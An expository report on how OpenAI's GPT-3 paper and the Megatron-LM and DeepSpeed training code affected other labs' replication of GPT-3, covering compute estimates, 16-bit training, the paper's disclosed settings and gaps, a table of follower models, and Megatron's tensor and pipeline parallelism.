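# How published recipes and open training code affected the replication of GPT-3

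## GPT-3, its followers and what it takes to train such a model

GPT-3 is a large language model that the American company OpenAI described in May 2020. A language model estimates which words are likely to come next in a text, and can write by doing this repeatedly. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside such a model, roughly ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. OpenAI published a long paper about it but did not release the trained parameters (the "weights") or the software used to train them. By August 2022 at least eleven other groups, in the United States, China, Britain, South Korea, Israel and France, had trained models with more than 100 billion parameters. All of them could read OpenAI's paper and download two free software packages for training models of this size, Nvidia's Megatron-LM and Microsoft's DeepSpeed.

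Other labs wanted a model like GPT-3 mainly because it needed so few examples to do a new task. Until then, companies that wanted a model to translate or answer questions usually fine-tuned one, training it further on thousands of labelled examples for each task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that GPT-3 could often pick up a task from ten to a hundred examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA, it scored 71.2% this way. A fine-tuned model that also answered from memory scored 60.5%, and a fine-tuned system that could look things up scored 68.0%. GPT-3 was still weak at some other tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. But OpenAI had trained eight models of different sizes, and the results improved fairly smoothly with size, so a rival had some reason to expect that the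 same spending would produce the same result. OpenAI also sold access to GPT-3 as an online service, which publicized the model more effectively than any benchmark. Naver in South Korea and several Chinese developers went on to train large models in their own languages.

### The arithmetic of a training run

Training starts with mostly random parameters. Software cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts each token from those before it. The loss is its average prediction error. After each batch of text, the software computes a gradient, which gives the direction and strength of the change to each parameter that would lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters accordingly. The learning rate sets the size of the adjustment. It is one of the hyperparameters, the settings that people choose rather than the model learning them. GPT-3's training repeated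 this cycle about a hundred thousand times, over 300 billion tokens.

The cost of all this is easy to estimate. Labs count training compute in FLOPs, single arithmetic operations on real numbers. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, so two FLOPs. Working out the gradient takes about twice as much again, so four more. With $N$ parameters and $D$ tokens, the total is

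$$C \approx 6ND = 6 \times (175 \times 10^9) \times (300 \times 10^9) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOPs}.$$

Brown and colleagues give 3.14 × 10²³ because they start from the unrounded figure of 174.6 billion parameters. The formula leaves out the attention operation, by which the model relates tokens to one another, but they estimate that this is usually less than a tenth of the total compute. Parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. PanGu-α, a Chinese model, has 207 billion parameters but was trained on only about 40 billion tokens. By the same formula, that comes to 5 × 10²² FLOPs, a sixth of GPT-3's compute.

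Training runs on GPUs, chips that carry out many such operations at once. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, whose theoretical peak is 125 trillion FLOPs a second. At that peak, a single V100 would have needed 80 years to train GPT-3. Real runs fall well short of the peak, and the share they reach is called utilisation. The model is also too large for one GPU's memory. Its 175 billion parameters take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the V100s common at the time held 32 gigabytes. Training also has to store gradients and the optimizer's own data. The lab must therefore spread the model over many chips that constantly exchange results, a problem that Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed address.

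### What a lab needs

To train a model like GPT-3, a lab first needs compute, because it can't use the other ingredients without it. Ben Cottier, who compiled a database of such models for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a range of $5 million to $33 million. The lab also needs data. OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of compressed text from a public web crawl down to 570 gigabytes. The third ingredient is a recipe, a written description of the run that covers the model's architecture, the data mixture, and settings such as the learning rate. The fourth is training code, which carries out the recipe and spreads the work over the chips. Published materials could help most directly with the last two, since a paper can supply a recipe and a download can supply training code.

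Training such a model also takes a working cluster and people who can keep a run going on it for weeks. The chips work in step, so one broken machine can halt the whole run. Engineers therefore save checkpoints, which are copies of the run's entire state. After a failure they restart from the last checkpoint and lose only the work done since. Meta, the owner of Facebook, trained a model of GPT-3's size on roughly a thousand newer Nvidia A100 chips between 5 November 2021 and 6 January 2022. According to calculations on the reference page *OPT 175B*, the training job was making progress for only 52 to 59% of that time. Meta AI's release announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, says the team's notes were published partly because they disclose the human effort a run takes when the hardware or the training itself becomes unstable.

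Instability in the training itself is more awkward to handle than a visible breakdown. The loss, which should gradually fall, suddenly jumps. If it comes back down by itself, engineers call the jump a loss spike and may do nothing. If it does not, the run has diverged, and the usual remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the jump and change something, often the learning rate. Tests on smaller models do not always reveal the problem in advance. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper on DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter model Gopher, describes tests of a memory-saving optimizer called Adafactor. It worked well on a model of 1.4 billion parameters, but at 7.1 billion the loss began to diverge in places, even at half the learning rate that the standard optimizer tolerated.

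A full-size run is also too expensive to repeat. When Brown and colleagues found that a bug had left some benchmark questions in GPT-3's training text, they reported the problem but could not afford to retrain the model.

### Sixteen-bit numbers

Some instability comes from how computers store numbers. Using 16 bits instead of the usual 32 saves memory and speeds up arithmetic, and labs could choose between two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16. Both divide their bits between an exponent, which sets how large or small a number can be, and a mantissa, which sets how closely spaced the numbers can be. FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, while BF16 has 8 and 7 (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*). FP16 therefore stops at about 65,000, while BF16 reaches 3.4 × 10³⁸, the same as the 32-bit format. But FP16 is more precise, as the next number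 it can store after 1 is about 1.001, compared with about 1.008 in BF16.

Gradients are often too small for the narrow range of FP16. Anything much below 2⁻²⁴, about 60 billionths, becomes zero, and training cannot improve a parameter whose gradient is zero. Loss scaling avoids this by multiplying the loss by a factor before the gradients are computed, which makes every gradient larger by the same factor. The software then divides the gradients by that factor before it updates the parameters. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017) reports a test on a network that finds objects in photographs. Training diverged without scaling, but a factor of 8 was enough for the network to match its 32-bit accuracy. Other networks need much larger factors. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) demonstrates this with a network whose first-layer gradients all become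 zero without scaling. At a factor of 65,536, 36% of them still do, and some are still lost until the factor reaches 2²⁸, about 268 million.

A factor that is too large also does harm, because gradients overflow to infinity and a single update can then ruin the model. Later software adjusts the factor during training, raising it after a run of updates without overflow and cutting it as soon as an overflow occurs. On a large cluster, the software must also ensure that all chips use the same factor before every update.

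*A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (2019) had already pointed out that BF16 makes loss scaling unnecessary, but Nvidia's chips supported the format only from the A100 onwards. OpenAI's V100s did not support it, and the GPT-3 paper's list of contributors credits one researcher with experiments on loss scaling.

BF16 can also lose small updates to rounding. If a parameter equals 1 and the update is 0.001, the result rounds back to 1, however often the step is repeated. DeepMind trained Gopher with its parameters in BF16 and found afterwards that many of them had gone long stretches without registering an update, which hurt the model. *Scaling Language Models* recommends keeping a 32-bit copy of the parameters just for the updates. In tests on a model with 417 million parameters, this matched full 32-bit training and ran 1.4 times as fast. Narang and colleagues had recommended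 much the same precaution for FP16 in 2017. That published advice did not keep DeepMind from having the problem in its own largest run, perhaps because BF16 had a reputation for needing no special care.

### Collins and the lasers

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people gain by doing the work and that papers and code do not fully convey. The classic study of it, Harry Collins's *The TEA Set* (1974), followed seven British laboratories that had built or were building a TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory had announced the device in early 1970, and many publications soon described it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version once could build another in a few days.

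Yet nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken on someone who had worked in one. He heard of two attempts to learn from a go-between who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser. Both failed. One group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run and gave up.

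Part of the explanation is secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article is "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough to let anyone else do it. The builders also did not know which details mattered. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and left the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a British laboratory found impossible. Another filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

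Only the second part is tacit knowledge in the strict sense. OpenAI's decision to withhold its training code belongs with the first, because the company had already written that knowledge down as a program. The comparison with the laser is limited because training code, unlike a laser, can be downloaded. A stranger can run it, including steps its makers never thought to mention in a paper. The code may still behave differently on another cluster, and it gives little guidance on whether to wait out a loss spike or go back to a checkpoint. Collins thought his case suited his argument unusually well because the field was new and the work was manual, and he allowed that someone might yet build the laser from published accounts. His study gives reason to look for tacit knowledge in the training of large models, but how much there was has to be established from each lab's record.

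### The followers

The table covers the main dense models of at least 100 billion parameters up to August 2022. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. The table excludes sparse models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, because they can reach very large parameter counts with much less compute and would confuse the comparison.

| Model | Developer | Training finished | Published | Parameters (billions) | Training software |
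|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | not disclosed | May 2020 | 175 | OpenAI's own, unreleased |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | about Oct 2020 | Apr 2021 | 207 | Huawei's MindSpore |
| Gopher | DeepMind | Dec 2020 | Dec 2021 | 280 | JAX and Haiku, from Google and DeepMind |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver | about May 2021 | May 2021 | 204 | Megatron-LM (for the 82-billion version) |
| Jurassic-1 Jumbo | AI21 Labs | about Jun 2021 | Aug 2021 | 178 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
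| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | about Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | 530 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about Jul 2021 | Oct 2021 | 245 | unclear |
| LaMDA (base model) | Google | before Sep 2021 | Sep 2021 | 137 | Google's Lingvo |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | about Sep 2021 | Dec 2021 | 260 | Baidu's PaddlePaddle |
| PaLM | Google | about Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | 540 | Google's JAX and Pathways |
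| OPT-175B | Meta | Jan 2022 | May 2022 | 175 | Meta's metaseq, with parts of Megatron-LM |
| BLOOM | BigScience | Jul 2022 | Jul 2022 | 176 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | Jul 2022 | Aug 2022 | 130 | Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed |

Cottier estimated the finishing dates marked "about", and he warns that his database is incomplete and that its sources are not always the most reliable. His range for Jurassic-1 Jumbo is April to August 2021.

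The table's two date columns give different lags behind GPT-3. DeepMind finished Gopher seven months after OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper but did not publish its own results for another year, which makes the lag nineteen months by publication date. For OPT-175B the two figures are twenty and twenty-four months. The finishing date is the better guide to what a lab was able to do, and the publication date to when others could learn from it. Both lags are counted from the GPT-3 paper's publication, although OpenAI had finished training the model before then. Brown and colleagues do not say when training ended, but counting from that date would make every lag in the table longer.

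### The counterfactual question

The table cannot show when these models would have appeared if OpenAI had not published its paper, if Nvidia and Microsoft had not released their code, or if neither had happened. Several other things changed over the same two years. The A100 replaced the V100, with about two and a half times the peak speed and, in its larger version, two and a half times the memory. The largest dense models had already grown from 1.5 billion parameters in 2019 to 17 billion in early 2020, and DeepMind had begun to scale up its language models before the GPT-3 paper came out.

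The GPT-3 paper showed that a model of this size worked and was worth having, and it also gave instructions for building one. A lab with experienced staff may not have needed the instructions. If OpenAI had announced GPT-3 through its online service and published no settings, such a lab might have lost very little time, while a newcomer might have lost a good deal.

The last column of the table allows a rough comparison by training code. Of the twelve followers, five ran on software from Google, Huawei or Baidu, including the two that finished first, so companies of that kind plainly did not need free training code. Six used Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed in whole or part, among them a start-up (AI21 Labs), a loose research collaboration (BigScience) and a university group (Tsinghua). The companies with their own software also had the most chips and the most experienced engineers, so the column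 cannot separate the effect of the code from the effect of those resources, or show whether the smaller teams could have managed without Megatron-LM or DeepSpeed.

One cannot work out the values of the paper and the code separately and add them up. A recipe is more useful to a team that already has software able to run it, and software for training a 175-billion-parameter model is of little use to a team that sees no reason to want one.

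## What the GPT-3 paper disclosed and what it left out

Most of the GPT-3 paper concerns the model's test results. The recipe fills about three pages of the main text and one page of appendices. Brown and colleagues could be brief because GPT-3 was largely an enlarged version of GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had released in 2019 along with much of its code. For details such as how to set the parameters before training starts, they refer readers to the GPT-2 paper.

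### Architecture and training settings

GPT-3 has 96 layers. Each token enters the first layer as a list of 12,288 numbers (the model's "width"), and each layer adjusts the list in turn. A layer has two parts. The attention part updates each token's list using the tokens before it, through 96 "heads" that work in parallel on 128 numbers each. The feed-forward part then processes each token separately, expanding its list to four times the width and shrinking it back.

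| Setting | Value for the 175-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|
| Layers | 96 |
| Width | 12,288 |
| Attention heads | 96, of 128 numbers each |
| Longest input | 2,048 tokens |
| Batch size | 3.2 million tokens, growing from 32,000 at the start |
| Peak learning rate | 0.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Learning-rate schedule | linear rise over 375 million tokens, then a cosine-shaped fall to 10% of the peak by 260 billion tokens, constant after that |
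| Optimizer | Adam, with β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.95, ε = 10⁻⁸ |
| Gradient clipping | 1.0 |
| Weight decay | 0.1 |
| Training length | 300 billion tokens |

Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's gradients and of their squares, and uses them to size each adjustment. The β settings control how far back the averages reach. With β₂ at 0.95, the average of the squares covers roughly the last 20 updates, compared with about 1,000 at Adam's usual setting of 0.999, so it reacts faster when gradients suddenly grow. Clipping also guards against jumps by shrinking the gradient as a whole to a length of 1.0 whenever it is longer. Weight decay pulls the parameters gently towards zero. A team without these settings would have had to train many models to find good values, so copying them saved money.

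Some entries are still ambiguous. The learning rate climbs to its peak over the first 375 million tokens, which would be 117 updates at the full batch size and about 11,700 at the starting size. The real number lies in between and depends on how quickly the batch size grew. Brown and colleagues report only that it grew over the first 4 to 12 billion tokens, a range that covers all their models, and give no figure for the largest.

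"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" gives the architecture, batch size and learning rate of all eight GPT-3 models. As the models grow from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, the learning rate falls to a tenth and the batch size grows about sixfold. The smallest model took about 1/1,400 of the largest one's compute, and the paper reports scores for every size, so a lab could train a small version and compare its scores with the published ones before paying for a full run.

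### Rebuilding the model from the table

The settings are complete enough to recover the parameter count. Write $d$ for the width. In each layer, the attention part has four matrices of $d \times d$ parameters. The feed-forward part has one matrix of $d \times 4d$ and another of $4d \times d$. Together that makes $4d^2 + 8d^2 = 12d^2$, and for 96 layers

$$12 \times 96 \times 12{,}288^2 \approx 173.95 \text{ billion}.$$

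The model also needs embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token and each position in the text. GPT-3 inherited GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a figure that a reader has to look up elsewhere, and it has 2,048 positions:

$$(50{,}257 + 2{,}048) \times 12{,}288 \approx 0.64 \text{ billion}.$$

The total is 174.59 billion parameters. The formula omits minor terms that add about 15 million, which brings the total to the 174.6 billion that Brown and colleagues use in their compute estimate.

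The same check reveals mistakes in other rows. The table lists a width of 5,140 for the 13-billion-parameter model, but its 40 heads of 128 numbers each make 5,120. The listed width is almost certainly a misprint, because the formula gives 12.85 billion parameters with 5,120, which matches the compute estimate, and 12.95 billion with 5,140.

The 1.3-billion-parameter row is harder to correct. It lists 24 attention heads of dimension 128, which gives a width of 3,072, but the stated width is 2,048. The parameter count is consistent with heads that total 2,048, so a reader has to choose between 16 heads of 128 and 32 heads of 64. The paper also calls its largest model "200B" in a few places. These errors don't affect the row for GPT-3 itself, but a careful lab would begin with the smaller models and would have to notice the errors and work around them.

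### The training text

Brown and colleagues list five sources of text. "Passes" in the table below means how many times training went through the source.

| Source | Tokens (billions) | Share of training | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 | 8% | 0.43 |
| English Wikipedia | 3 | 3% | 3.4 |

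Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages, and WebText2 is OpenAI's own collection of pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. OpenAI deliberately repeated the sources it thought best, so the model trained on Wikipedia more than three times but on less than half of the filtered Common Crawl. The figures in the WebText2 row are inconsistent. Its 22% share would be 66 billion tokens, or 3.5 passes through the dataset, but the table lists 2.9, and rounding is too small to explain the gap.

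The appendix on filtering is unusually exact. OpenAI trained a classifier, a simple statistical model, to tell its better sources from raw Common Crawl. The classifier gave every page a score $s$ between 0 and 1, and a random draw then decided whether the page stayed. The paper prints the rule as a line of code, which works out to

$$P(\text{keep}) = (2 - s)^{-9}.$$

The filter always kept a page with a score of 1. The chance of keeping a page was 42% at a score of 0.9, less than 3% at 0.5, and 1 in 512 at 0. OpenAI wanted mostly good pages, but also a few unlike the sources it used as examples of quality. It then removed near-duplicate documents, which cut the data by a further 10% on average. The paper does not give the amount of overlap that made a document a duplicate.

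Another lab could download Common Crawl and apply the same rule, but it could not train the same classifier, because the examples of good text included WebText and the book collections, which OpenAI never released. The paper describes Books1 and Books2 only as "two internet-based books corpora", although they supplied 16% of the training text. In a letter to the court in a copyright suit, OpenAI (2025) acknowledged that models up to GPT-3.5 had trained on books from LibGen, an online library of pirated works, and discussed Books1 and Books2 in that context. OpenAI maintains that this was fair use.

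OpenAI had deleted both collections in July 2022 and later recovered copies for the plaintiffs. Its reasons remain confidential. A judge overturned an order to hand over its lawyers' messages about the deletion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Ducks Order to Disclose Confidential Counsel Messages* (2026). In 2020, other labs had to guess what the collections contained and find substitutes.

### What else was missing

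The missing code, weights and data were obvious to any reader. Other gaps show up only when one tries to build the model.

In ordinary, dense attention, each token can draw on every token before it. GPT-3 alternates dense layers with "locally banded" ones, in which a token can draw only on its recent neighbours. Brown and colleagues do not give the width of the band. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two models that alternate in the same way, "following GPT-3", with a band of 128 tokens, but GPT-3's band may have had a different width.

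The missing details about GPT-3's banded attention probably made little difference to how much compute other labs needed. For each token, a layer's matrices take $24d^2$ FLOPs to make a prediction, where $d$ is the model's width, and comparing the token with 2,048 others takes about $4 \times 2{,}048 \times d$. At GPT-3's width, the second figure is under 3% of the first, so a lab that made every layer dense would have used only slightly more compute. The paper reports no test of whether banding changed the model's quality.

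The number format matters more, but the paper never states what precision OpenAI trained in. Its list of contributions credits Prafulla Dhariwal with memory savings for "fully half-precision training", which on V100 chips must mean FP16, and Aditya Ramesh with experiments on loss scaling. It does not report what either of them found.

Nine months later Ramesh was lead author on *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021), the paper on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. According to the paper, the hardest part of the project was getting the model to train in 16-bit precision beyond a billion parameters. The DALL-E team gave each of the model's 128 blocks its own loss-scaling factor, because gradients in different parts of the model differed too much in size for a single factor to work. In a test model with 2.8 billion parameters, one block needed a factor of around 2²⁴, or 17 million, while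 the others stayed within a narrow range. The team also kept some quantities in 32 bits, because 16-bit embeddings sometimes made training diverge early on.

Neither paper shows whether GPT-3 used the same method, but the DALL-E appendix shows that such advice can be written down in a page or two. At least some of what the GPT-3 paper left out here was therefore not tacit knowledge in Collins's strict sense.

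OpenAI disclosed just as little about how it spread the model across its GPUs. Brown and colleagues state that they split the work inside each matrix multiplication (tensor parallelism) and placed different layers on different GPUs (pipeline parallelism). They do not say how many GPUs they used, how many pieces they cut each layer into, or how long the run lasted, so a reader cannot work out their utilisation. They chose each model's dimensions partly to balance the load across their GPUs, and cite earlier evidence that the loss is not very sensitive to such choices. A lab that copied the 96 layers and the width of 12,288 was therefore copying dimensions chosen partly to suit OpenAI's cluster.

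Much of the difficulty in replicating GPT-3 lay in splitting such a large model across many machines. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes Connor Leahy, who had reproduced GPT-2 as a student and later worked on a copy of GPT-3. Leahy said that with GPT-2 one could "plug the parts together", but that he could not have managed the splitting for a model of GPT-3's size alone.

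The paper also discloses little about failures, reporting only the bug that left benchmark questions in the training text. It plots the loss of all eight models but mentions no spikes, restarts or abandoned runs. Training may have gone smoothly, or OpenAI may have left the problems out. Either way, a team whose run diverged could not learn from the paper whether OpenAI had met the same problem.

The contributions list gives some idea of how much work the paper left undescribed. Of the paper's 31 authors, 17 are credited with building the model and its training software, splitting the model across chips, saving memory, writing fast GPU routines or tuning the clusters. A rival could learn from the list which specialists to hire, but not how to do the work.

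### The news that scaling worked

An OpenAI employee told Shevlane that compute was the scarcest input to GPT-3, and that the algorithm and data mattered less because the model was so similar to GPT-2. If so, the recipe contained few secrets. The paper's more surprising result was that such a large increase in model size still improved performance.

In early 2020, researchers disagreed about whether making language models larger would keep improving them. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, doubling the size from Nvidia's 8-billion-parameter model to Microsoft's 17 billion had gained only 1.5%, and one group concluded that adding more hardware and data was "not the path forward". Brown and colleagues disputed this directly, reporting that GPT-3 scored 76% with no examples, 8 points above the previous best, and 86% with some. They also found that the loss kept falling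 along a regular curve, with at most a slight bend, as compute rose a hundredfold beyond the range tested before.

Several people have since described how this changed their minds. Leahy told Shevlane that researchers had widely thought scaling was "a very silly thing to do". The essayist Gwern wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that the continued gains surprised most people, including him. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, said in a 2024 remark quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog that in about 2011 he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger. He said the GPT-3 paper showed that one could simply train a bigger model. But Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer who had worked on language models, told Cottier that she did not find GPT-3 surprising, only impressive as engineering.

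OpenAI tried to avoid drawing attention to GPT-3. A staff member told Shevlane that the company had held the paper back for months, partly out of concern about speeding up the race to more general AI. Cottier's low-confidence guess is that training had ended in October 2019. According to the staff member, OpenAI then released "a really big, dull paper" with no blog post. The same person described the wait as tense because another lab might have published first, so at least some people at OpenAI thought rivals could be close.

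Public attention came later, after OpenAI opened its online service to a first group of users in June 2020 and they began posting what they had made with it. Google searches for "GPT-3" peaked in the week of 19–25 July, nearly two months after the paper appeared. Shevlane collected about 63,000 Twitter posts from 12–22 July and found that mentions rose from almost none to around 900 every three hours. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working software.

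### How much sooner?

Cottier estimates that GPT-3 came 11 months earlier than experts would have expected (90% interval 5 to 17 months), and that it sped up the scaling of language models at Google and DeepMind by six months (interval 1 to 18 months).

He reached the 11 months by averaging three estimates. For one of them he extended several trend lines of training compute by eye, up to the amount GPT-3 used. The lines gave dates from 9 to 75 months after the paper, and his weighted average was about 25. But such lines describe typical models, and GPT-3 was exceptionally large. He therefore also asked when the trend for language models would reach a tenth of GPT-3's compute, since models ten times above the trend were fairly common. That gave 2 months. The remaining estimate, 12 months, came from an offhand comment by one researcher who had trained large language models. With the weights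 he chose,

$$0.3 \times 25 + 0.5 \times 2 + 0.2 \times 12 \approx 11 \text{ months}.$$

The result depends mostly on how the three estimates are weighted. The same calculation gives about 5 months without the estimate from the trend for typical models, which Cottier thinks is probably too late. He also warns that the interval should be wider, because two of the three estimates share the same data.

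The six-month estimate is even less certain. Cottier started from the 11-month estimate and used his judgement to lower it, citing Turc's comment and the growing interest in large language models since 2018. Two comments pointed the other way, the one about the year and one from Geoffrey Irving of DeepMind, who told him that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" to scaling work already under way there. Cottier admits that he knew almost nothing about what either company had planned. A speed-up of some months is plausible, but the estimate rests on a few remarks and a trend line.

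In his six-month estimate, Cottier could not separate the effect of the paper from that of the publicity in July, or from whatever other labs had heard before the paper came out. Google and DeepMind were also the companies least likely to need OpenAI's settings, so the estimate mostly reflects a decision to build such models sooner. It does not measure how much time the published settings saved a smaller lab that had already decided to build one.

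## Nvidia's Megatron-LM: splitting one model across many GPUs

OpenAI said it had split GPT-3 both within its matrix multiplications and between its layers, but gave no details. Nvidia published working code for both methods in Megatron-LM, and later explained how to combine them and reported how fast the combination ran. It released the code for splitting a single layer before GPT-3 came out, and added the code for placing different layers on different GPUs at least a year later. Megatron needs both methods to train a model of GPT-3's size at a reasonable speed.

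The simplest way to use many GPUs is data parallelism. Each GPU holds a full copy of the model and works through a different part of the batch. The GPUs then average their gradients so every copy makes the same adjustment. This fails for GPT-3 because no single GPU can hold a copy. Data parallelism can also use at most one GPU for each sequence of text in the batch, or about 1,536 GPUs for GPT-3. Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, put the number of GPUs OpenAI used at roughly 10,000, though they cite no source.

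### Tensor parallelism

Megatron's original method splits the matrices inside each layer. The feed-forward part of a layer is the easiest place to see it. Write $X$ for the input, with one row per token, $A$ for the matrix that expands each token's list of numbers, and $B$ for the matrix that shrinks it back:

$$Y = \text{GeLU}(XA), \qquad Z = YB.$$

GeLU is a function that acts on each number separately. It leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero.

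1. Both GPUs start with the whole of $X$. One holds the left half of $A$'s columns, $A_1$, and the other holds the right half, $A_2$.
2. They compute $XA_1$ and $XA_2$. Each product is a finished half of $XA$, so each GPU can apply GeLU to its own half at once, which gives $Y_1$ and $Y_2$.
3. $B$ is cut the other way, by rows. The GPU with $Y_1$ holds the top half, $B_1$, and the GPU with $Y_2$ holds the bottom half, $B_2$.
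4. They compute $Y_1B_1$ and $Y_2B_2$. Each result has the full size of $Z$ but contains only part of every number, so the GPUs add them: $Z = Y_1B_1 + Y_2B_2$.

The GPUs exchange data only for that final sum. Cutting $A$ by rows would have required another exchange before GeLU, because each GPU would hold only a partial sum for each entry of $XA$, and GeLU of a sum is not the sum of the GeLUs. Suppose one GPU has 5 and the other has −4. The correct result is GeLU(1), about 0.84, but applying GeLU before adding gives almost exactly 5.

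In GPT-3, $A$ has 12,288 rows and 49,152 columns. With eight GPUs, each holds 6,144 columns of $A$ and the matching 6,144 rows of $B$. Attention is even easier to split because its 96 heads work independently, so each GPU can take twelve. It also ends in one sum across the GPUs, so a layer needs two sums when the model makes its prediction and two more when the software computes the gradient. According to Nvidia's *MegatronLM*, the page that announced the method, a programmer only has to add a few communication steps to an existing model and does not need a special compiler.

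The sums require the GPUs to exchange a lot of data, though. For one 2,048-token sequence, a layer's output is about 25 million numbers, or 50 megabytes in a 16-bit format. By the formula in Narayanan and colleagues' paper, each of the eight GPUs must send seven times that, about 350 megabytes, for every layer and every sequence. Nvidia's NVLink connections can carry this much data between GPUs in the same server, but the links between servers are slower. Narayanan and colleagues therefore advise splitting a layer over no more GPUs than one server contains, usually eight. A server with eight 80-gigabyte A100s is enough for models of up to about 20 billion parameters.

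### Pipeline parallelism

When a model is too large for one server, Megatron puts different layers on different servers. With eight stages, GPT-3's first twelve layers go on one server, the next twelve on another, and so on. Each stage sends the next only the output of its last layer and receives one set of gradients in return, so the slower links carry far less data than they would if each layer were split across servers.

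The drawback is that stages have to wait for one another. If the whole batch moved through the eight stages together, seven would always be idle. The software therefore cuts the batch into microbatches and sends them through one after another, so that different stages can work on different microbatches at the same time. Some idle time remains because all stages must finish the batch before the software updates the parameters.

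Let there be $p$ stages and $m$ microbatches, and let a stage take time $t_f$ for one microbatch's prediction and $t_b$ for its gradient. The useful work at each stage takes $m(t_f + t_b)$. The last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has passed through the other $p-1$ stages, which takes $(p-1)t_f$. At the end of the batch it finishes early and waits $(p-1)t_b$ while the last gradients travel back to the first stage. The other stages wait equally long in total, only at different moments. The ratio of idle time to useful time is

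$$\frac{(p-1)(t_f+t_b)}{m(t_f+t_b)} = \frac{p-1}{m}.$$

Nvidia's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* describes a configuration for GPT-3 on 1,024 GPUs that splits each layer eight ways and the stack of layers eight ways. One copy of the model then occupies 64 GPUs, and data parallelism runs 16 copies side by side. A batch of 1,536 sequences gives each copy 96 sequences. If each microbatch is a single sequence, the idle time is 7/96 of the useful time, or 7.3%. With eight microbatches, it would be 7/8 of the useful time, and the GPUs would be idle for nearly half of the run.

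Using many microbatches can take too much memory. A stage has to keep its intermediate results for each microbatch until the gradient comes back, so if it made all 96 predictions first, it would have to store 96 sets of results. Megatron uses an existing schedule in which each stage soon begins to alternate between making one prediction and computing one gradient, so it never stores more than eight sets.

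Narayanan and colleagues added a refinement called interleaving. The first stage's GPUs take layers 1 to 6 and 49 to 54 instead of layers 1 to 12, and the other stages' layers are divided in the same way. Each microbatch goes through the GPUs twice, in steps half as long, so the pipeline fills and empties in half the time. With $v$ blocks of layers per GPU, the idle ratio is $(p-1)/(vm)$, so in this example it falls from 7.3% to 3.6%. Interleaving also multiplies the communication between stages by $v$. The eight GPUs in a server all hold the same output, so to reduce traffic between servers, each sends a different eighth of it through its own network card, and the receiving server puts the pieces together. In Nvidia's tests, interleaving raised speed by 10% or more at small batch sizes and by less at large ones, where there was already little idle time.

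### When the code became public

Nvidia created the Megatron-LM repository in March 2019, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms. Shevlane dates the code's public release to August, and the paper followed in September. Nvidia had used the code to train an enlarged GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. This release supported tensor and data parallelism but not pipeline parallelism. In a 2020 tutorial at Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, Nvidia said that Megatron had been used to train Turing-NLG, Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter model.

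Narayanan added the pipeline code to the main version of Megatron, most likely between 11 September 2020 and 5 February 2021. The change replaced the old setting for splitting a model with two, one for each kind of parallelism. A copy of the repository at Oak Ridge National Laboratory shows the change without a date, so the range comes from the dates of the numbered versions around it, *Megatron-LM v1.1* (2020) and *Megatron-LM v2.1* (2021). The latest change in v2.1 concerns the send-and-receive calls that GPUs use to pass data to one another, as pipeline stages must.

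Nvidia's engineers recorded their changes on these dates, but the public may have received them later, because Nvidia wrote Megatron in an internal repository and copied it to a public one on GitHub. The latest change in *Megatron-LM v2.2* (2021), from 22 March, is a fix taken from the "development repo". *Megatron-LM v2.3* (2021), from 11 April, merges Nvidia's main version into a branch called "github-main". Outsiders may have had the pipeline code by February 2021, and they certainly had it by April, when the paper directed readers to the repository.

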